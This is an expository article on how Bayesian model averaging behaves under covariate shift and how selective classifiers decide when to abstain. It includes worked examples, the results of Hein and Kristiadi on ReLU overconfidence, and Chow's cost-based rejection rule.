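# Bayesian uncertainty under covariate shift and classifiers that abstain

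## What are covariate shift, Bayesian prediction and abstention?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph or "ill" or "healthy" to a list of symptoms. Machine learning produces classifiers by fitting a model to labelled examples. The textbook methods assume that later inputs will come from the same distribution as the examples, but often they don't. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. One approach to this problem combines two older ideas, Bayesian prediction and selective classification. Bayesian prediction averages over all the models that fit the training data instead of relying on one, so its confidence should drop where those models disagree. Selective classification lets a classifier abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is low, so that a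 person can take over the case.

### Covariate shift and its relatives

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label. The joint distribution of the two always splits into $p(x)$, which describes how often each input turns up, and $p(y|x)$, which gives the probability of each label once the input is known. Under covariate shift, as Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, define it, the training and test distributions differ only in the first factor:

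$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y) = p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y|x), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(x,y) = p_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(y|x).$$

Statisticians call input variables "covariates". Amos Storkey gives a typical example of covariate shift in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Someone wants to predict a person's risk of lung cancer in five years' time from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban then changes how many people smoke and how much, but the risk for a given smoking habit stays the same.

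Storkey points out that covariate shift therefore does no harm to a model that has $p(y|x)$ right. For example, one smoker's risk does not depend on how many other people smoke. Covariate shift causes problems when the model is wrong for some inputs. A straight line fitted to a curved relation may be accurate over the range of the training inputs and very inaccurate outside it. A more flexible model can follow the curve, but nothing constrains its predictions where there are no data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns from photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons of them. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so $p(y|x)$ has not changed, but a line drawing lacks the fur texture that the model may have learned to rely on.

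In label shift, the converse of covariate shift, the proportions of the labels, $p(y)$, change, while $p(x|y)$, the distribution of inputs within each label, stays fixed. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2018), in *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift*, illustrate it with an outbreak in which a disease causes the same symptoms as before but many more people have it. The distribution of inputs changes, as in covariate shift, because more people with symptoms turn up at the clinic. But $p(y|x)$ changes too, because the same symptom is now stronger evidence of the disease. Suppose that 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy people have a fever. If 1% of the population is infected, a person with a fever has about an 8% chance of having the disease. If 20% are infected, the chance is about 69%. As a rule of thumb, *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests assuming covariate shift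 where the input causes the label, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Both assumptions can hold at once in special cases, for instance when the input determines the label.

In concept shift, the labelling rule $p(y|x)$ changes, even if the inputs do not. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of newspaper articles, which count as local or world news depending on where the newspaper is. *Dive into Deep Learning* considers an extreme case in which every cat is relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat", while the pictures stay the same. A method that uses only the inputs could not detect this change, however good its uncertainty estimates, so the case for Bayesian abstention applies primarily to covariate shift.

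Real shifts seldom change only $p(x)$. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had plenty of samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it used blood from university students as the healthy group. The textbook calls this extreme covariate shift, since the patients tested in practice would look nothing like this mixture. By the definition above, $p(y|x)$ differed as well, because nearly every older man in the training data was ill, which is not true of older men in general.

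Missing inputs can also change $p(y|x)$, though less visibly. Suppose someone trains a model to predict income from schooling and occupation in one state, then uses it in another where wages are higher. The same schooling and occupation now go with a different income, so $p(y|x)$ has changed. If the inputs had included the local wage level, this would have been covariate shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says that changes in $p(y|x)$ are common in tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as census records) because of missing variables and hidden confounders. It finds that input shifts are prevalent in computer vision because people label images consistently. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined naturally occurring shifts across five tabular datasets and found that changes in $p(y|x)$ were the most prevalent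 type, although research concentrates on changes in $p(x)$. Results that assume pure covariate shift are therefore more likely to hold for photographs than for personal records.

Calling $p(y|x)$ "unchanged" can also be a problem, because a distribution determines $p(y|x)$ only for inputs that it can produce. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that when some test inputs lie outside the region that the training inputs cover, the training version of $p(y|x)$ can take any value there without contradicting the training distribution. The average difference between the old and new labelling rules then has no definite value. For example, when the training inputs are photographs, the claim that a cartoon cat should be labelled "cat" is an assumption based on what people know about cats, and more photographs would not confirm it.

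The same gap limits the standard correction for covariate shift, which weights each training example by $p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$ so that examples resembling the test inputs count for more. The ratio is infinite wherever $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is zero and $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ is not. Estimating it also requires a sample of test inputs, which is often unavailable at training time. Izmailov and colleagues study the setting without such a sample and note that researchers often use Bayesian methods there.

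### Bayesian prediction

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called its weights, to turn an input into a probability for each label. Each complete setting of the weights, written $w$, is a hypothesis about how labels depend on inputs. Ordinary training looks for one good $w$, whereas Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every possible $w$.

The prior $p(w)$ is the probability of a setting before any data have come in. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}|w)$ is the probability of the observed training labels if $w$ were the truth. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $n$ independent examples it is the product of the probabilities that $w$ gives to the individual labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each setting after seeing the data:

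$$p(w|\mathcal{D}) = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i|x_i,w)\;p(w)}{\int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i|x_i,w')\;p(w')\,dw'}.$$

The denominator is the same for every $w$ and only makes the probabilities add up to one. To predict the label of a new input $x$, one takes the prediction of every setting and averages them, with the posterior as the weight:

$$p(y|x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y|x,w)\;p(w|\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

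This average is the posterior predictive, and predicting with it is called Bayesian model averaging. The usual alternative is the MAP ("maximum a posteriori") model, the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density. This setting maximises $\log p(\mathcal{D}|w) + \log p(w)$. The second term is a regulariser, a penalty that discourages extreme weights. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, for example, the penalty grows with the square of each weight and pushes weights towards zero if they do not help to fit the data. Izmailov and colleagues describe MAP estimation as the standard way to train neural networks and use it as their baseline.

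A toy case makes the difference visible. Suppose that there are only three settings, A, B and C, with equal prior probabilities, and that the training labels have probability 0.3 under A, 0.2 under B and zero under C. The posterior probabilities are then 0.6, 0.4 and 0. For a new photograph, A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1. The posterior predictive for "cat" is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58.$$

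The MAP model is A, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. If A and B both give 0.9 for another photograph, the average is also 0.9, and the two methods make the same prediction. For an actual network, the average is an integral over a space with one dimension per weight. Nobody can compute that integral exactly, so in practice Bayesian prediction for neural networks is always approximate.

A probability near one half can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if we knew the true $p(y|x)$, as when a photograph is so blurred that it might show either animal. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true $p(y|x)$, and more data could remove it. The 0.58 above reflects some of each, and separating them requires also measuring how the individual settings disagree.

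A classifier's probabilities are more useful if they are calibrated, meaning that they agree with observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the answers that a calibrated classifier gives with 80% probability are right. But a calibrated classifier may still be unable to tell cases apart. Alexandari and colleagues mention a problem with one positive case for every nine negative ones, where a calibrated model without any other information would put the probability of a positive at 0.1. A model that returned 0.1 for every case would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help distinguish positive cases from negative ones. Calibration also depends on the distribution of cases. If half of tomorrow's cases are positive, the same answer of 0.1 will be far too low, even though the model has not changed.

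### Selective classifiers

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a pair $(h,g)$. The predictor $h$ maps an input to a label, and $g$ gives a confidence score. For a threshold $\tau$, the pair outputs $h(x)$ if the score of $x$ is at least $\tau$, and abstains otherwise. The score is often the probability of the most probable label, but it can be any number that tends to be higher for correct answers, since it is used only to rank inputs and compare them with $\tau$.

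Two numbers describe how such a classifier performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. (Rabanser and Papernot work with selective accuracy, which is one minus the selective risk.) Take ten inputs with these scores, and a threshold of 0.80:

| Score | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
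| Label from $h$ | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Outcome at 0.80 | answer | answer | answer | answer | answer | answer | answer | abstain | abstain | abstain |

The classifier answers seven inputs out of ten, so coverage is 70%. One of the seven answers is wrong, so selective risk is 1/7, or about 14%. Without the option to abstain, it would have made three errors in ten. Abstaining avoids two of those errors but also withholds one correct answer, at score 0.58. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would leave four answers, all correct, which would reduce coverage to 40% and selective risk to zero. Neither number means much without the other, because a classifier can usually achieve a low selective risk by refusing to answer nearly everything.

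Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from some distribution other than the training one. Alexandari and colleagues distinguish this task from abstention. A classifier may need to abstain on a blurred photograph even when such photographs are typical of the training set, and it may easily label a cartoon that is unlike anything in that set.

The posterior predictive gives both parts of a selective classifier. The prediction $h(x)$ is the label with the highest averaged probability, and $g(x)$ is that probability. In the toy case above, averaging gave "cat" 0.58 and the MAP model gave it 0.9. If the classifier has to answer every time, both methods answer "cat". With a threshold of 0.80, the classifier abstains if it uses the averaged prediction and answers if it uses the MAP prediction. An estimate of uncertainty is useful only if some decision depends on it.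 Storkey makes this point with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, since the difference between them may not change what anyone does with the classifier.

Uncertainty estimates could inform many decisions, such as whether a doctor orders a second test or an engineer collects more labels for the kinds of cases where predictions are uncertain. Abstaining is the simplest of these decisions because it needs only a score and a threshold, though the right threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a referral. Alexandari and colleagues describe a medical example, a neural network by Leibig and colleagues (2017) that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that threatens sight. Leibig and colleagues estimated the network's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, an approximate Bayesian method that runs the network many times with a random part of it switched off and records how much the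 output varies. By abstaining on the uncertain cases, they aimed to exceed the British screening guideline of catching 85% of diseased eyes and clearing 80% of healthy ones.

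## Why should Bayesian predictions stay useful when the inputs change?

A Bayesian prediction for a new input depends on the training data, the prior and the input itself, but not on how often such inputs occur. If a shift changes only that frequency, the prediction for each input is as good as it was before. This argument is the main reason to expect Bayesian methods to stay useful under covariate shift, but it holds only under demanding conditions.

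### The argument and its conditions

Let $w$ stand, as before, for the parameters of $p(y|x)$, and let $\nu$ stand for the parameters of the input distribution $p(x)$. In the lung cancer example, $\nu$ would describe how much people smoke and $w$ how smoking affects their risk. Suppose that the two are independent a priori, so that finding out how much people smoke would tell us nothing about how dangerous smoking is. The posterior after $n$ labelled examples then splits into two factors:

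$$p(w,\nu|\mathcal{D}) \propto \Big[p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i|x_i,w)\Big]\Big[p(\nu)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i|\nu)\Big].$$

Only the left bracket contains $w$, and it does not contain $\nu$. So even knowing the input distribution completely would not change the posterior over $w$, as Seeger (2009) points out in *A Taxonomy for Semi-Supervised Learning Methods*. The training inputs still matter, because each $x_i$ determines which part of the rule its label tests. If the dataset has no heavy smokers, the posterior stays broad about them.

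Now take a new input $x$ from some other distribution. In principle its arrival could be evidence about $w$, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

$$p(w|\mathcal{D},x) = p(w|\mathcal{D})\,\frac{p(x|\mathcal{D},w)}{p(x|\mathcal{D})}.$$

If the process that produced $x$ does not depend on the true $w$, the fraction equals one and the posterior does not change. The posterior predictive is then the right probability for the label of $x$, given all the information available to the classifier. $x$ does not need to resemble the training inputs. Someone could even study the training data and pick the inputs on which the surviving hypotheses disagree most. The probabilities would still be right, because that person has no more information about $w$ than the classifier does.

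In the collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Lars Kai Hansen derives the same condition in a different way. He assumes that the true parameters are drawn at random and finds the predictor with the lowest expected squared error. This predictor is a posterior average in which $x$ counts as one more piece of data. It reduces to the usual posterior average only if $p(x)$ and $p(y|x)$ share no parameters. Under label shift, they share the prevalence of the disease. If many patients have fevers, an outbreak is more likely, so any one of those patients is more likely to be infected.

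The argument also requires $p(y|x)$ to stay the same, since the posterior describes the rule behind the training labels. The prior must give the true rule a nonzero probability, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Finally, the posterior and the average must be computed exactly. Even so, Izmailov and colleagues found that very accurate averaging can do worse than a MAP model, because weights that the training data do not constrain keep their prior distribution.

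Almost any prior that covers the truth leads to good predictions if there are enough labels in the right places. When labels are few, covering the truth isn't enough, and the probabilities are right only if the prior also matches how often different rules actually occur. Hansen notes that any other prior can be expected to raise the error, but nobody knows these frequencies for the weights of a neural network.

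### An adversary who knows the truth

The argument fails if someone who knows the true $w$ chooses the inputs. Suppose that 100 equally probable hypotheses remain after training, and that each labels a different photograph "dog" and every other photograph "cat". For each of these 100 photographs, 99 hypotheses give "cat", so the posterior predictive probability of "cat" is 0.99. If someone who doesn't know $w$ picks one of them, "cat" is right 99 times out of 100. But an adversary who knows $w$ can pick the one whose true label is "dog", and the classifier will answer "cat" with 99% confidence, even if it abstains whenever its confidence is below 95%.

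A Bayesian who knew about the adversary would get the right answer. They would infer from the choice of photograph 37 that hypothesis 37 is true, because the adversary would otherwise have chosen a different photograph. In the formula above, $p(x|\mathcal{D},w)$ would no longer cancel. But this requires an accurate model of how the adversary chooses, which is seldom available.

Spam is a practical case, since senders change their wording to get past filters. In the same collection, Amir Globerson and colleagues train a linear spam filter for the worst case instead of averaging over hypotheses. Their method assumes that an adversary will delete the few words that best identify each email's class. They trained the filter on 4,000 emails from one inbox and tested it on 7,500 from three others. It classified 86.6% of them correctly, compared with 77.2% for a support vector machine, a standard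 linear classifier. Nobody had deleted any words from the test emails, so a filter that relied less on a few words was also more accurate after an ordinary change of inbox.

### Shape or background

A small example shows the effect of averaging without an adversary. A classifier has to tell cows from camels. In every training photograph, cow-shaped animals stand on grass and camel-shaped animals stand on sand. A random 5% of the labels are wrong. Suppose there are only two hypotheses: the label follows the animal's shape, or it follows the background. Each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.95 to the label that its cue indicates.

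If $k$ of the $n$ training labels disagree with the cues, the labels have the same likelihood under both hypotheses, $0.95^{\,n-k} \times 0.05^{\,k}$. The likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, so the posterior equals the prior, and would still do so after a million more photographs of the same kind.

Now the classifier receives a photograph of a cow on a beach. With equal priors, the posterior predictive for "cow" is

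$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.50.$$

If the prior gives 0.8 to shape and 0.2 to background, it is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77$. The MAP model under this prior is the shape hypothesis alone, which gives 0.95. The table shows the probability of the label that the shape indicates:

| Prediction | Shape and background agree | Shape and background conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Average, equal priors | 0.95 | 0.50 |
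| Average, priors of 0.8 (shape) and 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| MAP model, same unequal priors | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With an abstention threshold of 0.90, the averaged classifier answers whenever the cues agree and abstains whenever they conflict, under either prior and however common conflicts become. The MAP classifier always answers and cannot distinguish the two kinds of photograph.

The 0.77 probability of "cow" for a cow on sand is calibrated across many such problems, provided that shape is the true rule in 80% of them, but it is not calibrated within any single problem. Within one problem, the labels follow the same rule throughout, so "cow" will be correct for 95% of cows on sand if that rule is shape and 5% if it is background. If the rule is background and the threshold is 0.75, the classifier will answer "cow" for every cow on sand and be wrong 95% of the time.

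Until a conflicting photograph is labeled, the prediction for such photographs depends on the prior. A single label can change it substantially. The label "cow" on a photograph of a cow on sand is 19 times as probable under the shape hypothesis as under the alternative. With equal priors, that one label raises the probability of the shape hypothesis to 0.95, and the prediction for the next conflicting photograph from 0.50 to about 0.91.

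Corfield's *Projection and Projectability* relates covariate shift to a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955, in which the same observations support incompatible predictions. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and first observed later. Every emerald seen before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for emeralds first seen afterwards. The date of observation is an input here, and the later emeralds lie outside its training range. According to Corfield, people expect those emeralds to be green because of background knowledge. Nothing in mineralogy or optics connects an emerald's colour with the date of its discovery.

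He also gives a machine learning example in which the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images of handwritten digits and in 20% of the test images. Most people would ignore the difference, because they know that this pixel has no bearing on which digit someone wrote. They would be much less sure that they could ignore it if the same numbers described variables with meaningless names. A Bayesian expresses such knowledge through the prior, which also determines where there can be doubt. If the prior left out the background hypothesis, the average for a cow on sand would be 0.95, the same as for the MAP model.

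### Doubt that grows with distance

The two hypotheses about cows and camels either agree completely or disagree completely. When parameters are continuous, hypotheses disagree by degrees, and they usually disagree more about inputs far from the data. Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a label, shows this in a formula. Suppose that the data follow a straight line plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that the prior is nearly flat. The posterior variance of the line's height at $x$ is then

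$$s^2(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2\,(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the training inputs. All the plausible lines pass close together through the middle of the data, but their slopes differ slightly, so they fan out on either side. For example, take 25 training points whose inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and noise of variance 1. The variance $s^2$ is 0.04 at the centre and 4.04 ten units away. The noise adds another 1 to the variance of a new observation in both places.

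The general form of this variance is $s^2 = \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$. Here $\phi$ is the list of features that the model computes from the input, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the posterior over the weights. The same expression applies to a classifier with two labels that computes a score $a = w^\top\phi$ and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-a})$. If the posterior over the weights is Gaussian, the score at a given input has a Gaussian distribution with some mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The average of the sigmoid over this distribution has no exact formula, but Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use an approximation from the early 1990s:

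$$p \approx \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

For a mean score of $m = 4$, it gives these probabilities:

| Variance of the score, $s^2$ | 0 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

At $s^2 = 0$ the average equals the MAP prediction. At $s^2 = 25$ the standard deviation is 5, so about 21% of the posterior has a negative score and predicts the other label, which the MAP prediction doesn't take into account.

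### ReLU networks far from the data

The table keeps $m$ fixed, but in most neural networks $m$ also grows as inputs move away from the data, and this growth makes ordinary networks overconfident. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every label's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

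Suppose an input moves away from the origin in a straight line. There are only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to the distance. The network converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, the version of the sigmoid for several labels, so the probability of the top label approaches one. Hein and colleagues show that this happens in almost every direction, under the weak condition that no two labels' scores have the same slopes within a region. The confidence comes from extending a linear function, without support from any training example.

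Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant. The gap between scores still grows without limit, only more slowly. Abstaining when probabilities are low does not help either, because the probabilities are high. The problem depends on the type of network, however. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on how close an input is to stored examples, give all labels nearly equal probability far from the data. They also note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the data.

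Kristiadi and colleagues proved that averaging puts a ceiling on this confidence for classifiers with two labels. The simplest version of their result treats only the last layer as uncertain. The earlier layers compute the features $\phi$, and the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. As $\phi$ gets longer, the mean score $m = \mu^\top\phi$ grows at most in proportion to its length. The standard deviation $s$ grows at least in proportion, provided that the weights have some variance in every direction. The length therefore cancels in the approximate formula, which leaves

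$$\text{confidence} \le \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance that the weights have in any direction. A similar bound holds when all the layers are uncertain.

Suppose an input has $m = 4$ and $s = 5$, and both grow in proportion to the distance. The MAP model's confidence is 0.98 at the original distance, 0.9997 at twice that distance and practically 1 at ten times that distance. The averaged confidence starts at 0.77 and never exceeds about 0.78.

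However, this upper bound on confidence may be too high to be useful. If $\lVert\mu\rVert = 1$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$, it is only about one part in ten million below 1. The bound also depends partly on the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues show that when the Gaussian comes from a standard approximation to the posterior around the MAP weights, a broader prior lowers the confidence and a very narrow one returns it to the MAP level. But a prior broad enough to remove all overconfidence far from the training data also makes the network underconfident near it. The theorems don't require the Gaussian to be a posterior, so they show that some spread in the weights limits confidence, but not that the resulting probabilities are correct.

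The formula divides $m$ by a positive number, which never changes its sign, so the averaged classifier chooses the same label as the MAP model for every input. This averaging therefore cannot make a two-label classifier more accurate. It can only improve decisions that use the confidence, such as abstaining. When only the last layer is uncertain, the variance depends on the input only through its features, so distance from the training data can lower the confidence only if it changes the features. If the earlier layers compute the same features for a strange image as for a familiar one, the two predictions have the same confidence.

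### When the model class is wrong

So far we have assumed that the prior includes the true rule. If no setting of the parameters matches the true rule, the best setting depends on which inputs matter, and it makes sense to account for the shift during training. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed the density-ratio weighting described earlier to handle this case.

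The weights are unnecessary when the model class contains the true model, as Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3*. At every input, the true parameters give the label the highest expected log-probability, so they also give the highest average under any distribution of inputs.

A straight line fitted to a curve can predict poorly when the inputs change. Suppose the true function is $y = x^2$, with training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2 and test inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. With plenty of data, the unweighted least-squares line is $2x - 0.67$. The weighted fit gives no weight to training inputs below 1, and its line is $3x - 2.17$. The unweighted line's mean squared error on the test inputs is 0.089, 16 times the weighted line's 0.0056. Bayesian averaging would not solve this problem, because as training data accumulate, the posterior narrows around the unweighted line and $s^2$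 falls towards zero even though the line is wrong.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) makes the contrast precise. It proves that when the model class is right, ordinary unweighted fitting has the best worst-case error of any method, up to a constant factor, for a large set of problems. Apart from logarithmic factors, its excess loss on the test inputs shrinks as

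$$\frac{\text{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n},$$

where $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how precisely the training inputs determine the parameters and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how strongly the predictions for test inputs depend on them. In linear regression with a flat prior, this quantity is the average of $s^2(x)$ over the test inputs, in units of the noise variance. In other words, the variance that a Bayesian model reports far from its data is the expected squared error of the ordinary fit there. When the model class is wrong in certain ways, the paper finds that weighted fitting has the best worst-case error, provided that the density ratio stays bounded.

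No model of real data is exactly right, and researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In the discussion that closes the collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shimodaira says that models of molecular evolution, his later field, are always considerably wrong given the size of the datasets. Masashi Sugiyama argues that even a sufficiently flexible model doesn't remove the need for weights, because people must choose among models of different complexity, and to reject the wrong ones they must estimate how each would perform on the test inputs. Arthur Gretton reports that with plenty of data and careful model selection, he and his colleagues found fairly small differences between weighted and unweighted training, and weighting did not always help. Weighting can make the fit less stable, because a few examples with large weights can dominate it. The same ratio can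 also be used to reweight the cases that set an abstention threshold.

A Bayesian can also admit that the model is wrong and let its parameters change with the inputs. Hansen tested this by fitting straight lines to a wavy function, using 1,000 labelled points from before the shift and 10 from after it. One prior tied the line after the shift to the line before it, and the other ignored the old data. Over 50 simulated datasets, the tied prior gave consistently lower errors when the shift was small, but ignoring the old data was as good or better when the shift was larger. This is because a line fitted to one part of the curve approximates nearby parts reasonably well but is misleading further away.

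### What unlabelled test inputs can add

A classifier's users can often collect many unlabelled test inputs. Under the independence assumption, these inputs carry no information about $w$, because they appear only in the factor for $\nu$ in the first formula above. Ten thousand unlabelled photographs of cows on beaches would show that conflicts between shape and background are now common, but not which cue the labels follow.

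Unlabelled inputs become useful if the prior links $w$ to the input distribution. Seeger proposed such a link in *Input-dependent Regularization of Conditional Density Models*, and Zhou and Levine, in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* (2021), extended it to shifted inputs. They assume that test inputs tend to have clear labels. If someone uses a classifier for cars and bicycles, for instance, most of the pictures they give it will show one or the other. The measure of clarity is the entropy $H$ of a hypothesis's prediction, which is zero for a certain answer and highest when all labels are equally probable. For $m$ unlabelled test inputs $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_m$, the log-posterior becomes, up to a constant,

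$$\log p(w) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i|x_i,w) - \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} H(y|\tilde{x}_j,w).$$

The last term lowers the probability of hypotheses that make uncertain predictions on the test inputs. The designer has to choose $\alpha$, which sets the strength of this effect.

The new term makes no difference for cows on beaches, because both hypotheses give one label probability 0.95 and so have the same entropy. Suppose instead that the test photographs show animals in snow, where the background hypothesis gives each label probability 0.5. Its entropy is then 0.69, against 0.20 for the shape hypothesis. With $\alpha = 4$ and equal priors, the probability of the shape hypothesis rises to about 0.88 without any new labels. This increase comes entirely from the assumption that the animals in the snow have clear labels.

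The assumption can be false. If the shift is bad weather that makes many photographs unreadable, the entropy term favours hypotheses that are confident about those photographs. Seeger warns that unlabelled data can concentrate the posterior around poor models when a rigid link between $w$ and the inputs does not hold, and says this happens unexpectedly in practical as well as artificial settings.

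Zhou and Levine reduce part of this risk by averaging. The entropy term pushes every hypothesis towards confident answers, so a single network fitted this way is likely to be overconfident. They train several networks from different random starts and store an approximate posterior for each, so they no longer need the training data. They then adapt each network to the unlabelled test inputs and average the predictions. If the networks confidently choose different labels, the averaged prediction is still uncertain. In tests on corrupted images, natural shifts and changes of image domain, Zhou and Levine report better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than earlier methods of adapting to test inputs. Averaging does not protect against an error that all the networks share. If they have all learned to rely on the background, adaptation can make them all more confident in the same wrong label.

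## When should a classifier abstain, and how is abstention scored?

The thresholds in the examples so far, such as 0.80 and 0.90, were arbitrary. In 1970, Chi-Keung Chow showed how to derive the threshold from the penalty for an abstention relative to the penalty for an error.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$. If the true probability of label $y$ for an input $x$ is $p(y|x)$, then answering $y$ costs $1-p(y|x)$ on average. The cheapest answer is the most probable label, and abstaining is cheaper still if that label's chance of being wrong exceeds $c$. So the classifier should answer only if

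$$\max_y\, p(y|x) \;\ge\; 1-c.$$

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of $c = 0.1$, the classifier should answer when its top label has a probability of at least 0.9. The total loss is a sum over inputs, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input also minimizes the expected total.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a wrong diagnosis costs a clinic £2,000 and a specialist's review costs £200, then $c = 0.1$. With two labels, the top label has a probability of at least 0.5, so a classifier never needs to abstain if $c$ is 0.5 or more.

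The penalty for abstaining may differ between inputs, for instance because reviews cost more at night. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes this penalty as $c(x)$, which makes the threshold $1-c(x)$. Some errors may also have a higher penalty than others. Suppose the penalty is 1 for missing a disease, 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.1 for a referral. If the patient is ill with probability $q$, the expected penalty is $q$ for answering "healthy" and $0.2(1-q)$ for answering "ill". The classifier should answer "healthy" when $q$ is below 0.1, answer "ill" when it is above 0.5, and refer the patient in between.

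### Limits on risk or coverage

People often don't know $c$. A hospital may instead require that at most 5% of the answers are wrong, or that the classifier handles at least 70% of the cases. These requirements lead to the same kind of rule. Suppose that a classifier answers an input with a 30% chance of error and abstains on another with a 10% chance. Swapping the two would lower the selective risk and leave coverage unchanged. The best policy at any coverage is therefore to answer the inputs with the lowest chance of error. If the limit is on risk, the classifier should add inputs in the same order until the average error reaches the limit. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace the proofs that all three versions of the problem call for a threshold on the chance of error. (If many inputs have exactly the same chance of error, the classifier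 may have to answer only some of them.)

For example, take a problem with two labels in which the chance of error varies evenly between 0 and 0.5. A classifier that answers whenever this chance is at most $t$ has a coverage of $2t$ and a selective risk of $t/2$:

| Requirement | Answer if the top probability is at least | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining costs 0.1 | 0.90 | 20% | 5% |
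| Selective risk of at most 10% | 0.80 | 40% | 10% |
| Coverage of at least 70% | 0.65 | 70% | 17.5% |

A limit on selective risk applies to the average error over the inputs the classifier answers, so in the second row the classifier gives some answers with a 20% chance of being wrong.

Chow's threshold depends only on the cost, so it doesn't need to change under covariate shift. If hard inputs become more common, a threshold of 0.90 leads to more abstentions but still gives the lowest total cost, as long as the probabilities are right. The thresholds for a given risk or coverage depend on how often each kind of input occurs, so they have to change when $p(x)$ does.

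In practice, people who want a target coverage set the threshold on a validation set, a sample of labelled examples not used in training. Rabanser and Papernot note that this adds some noise. If the target coverage is $\kappa$ and the validation set has $m$ inputs, the actual coverage typically misses the target by about $\sqrt{\kappa(1-\kappa)/m}$. For a target of 90% and 1,000 validation inputs, that is about one percentage point.

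### Using the posterior predictive

Chow's rule assumes that we know $p(y|x)$. If we know only the posterior over the weights, we can average the cost of answering $y$ over that posterior:

$$\int \big[1-p(y|x,w)\big]\,p(w|\mathcal{D})\,dw = 1-p(y|x,\mathcal{D}).$$

The rule therefore stays the same, with the posterior predictive in place of the true probability.

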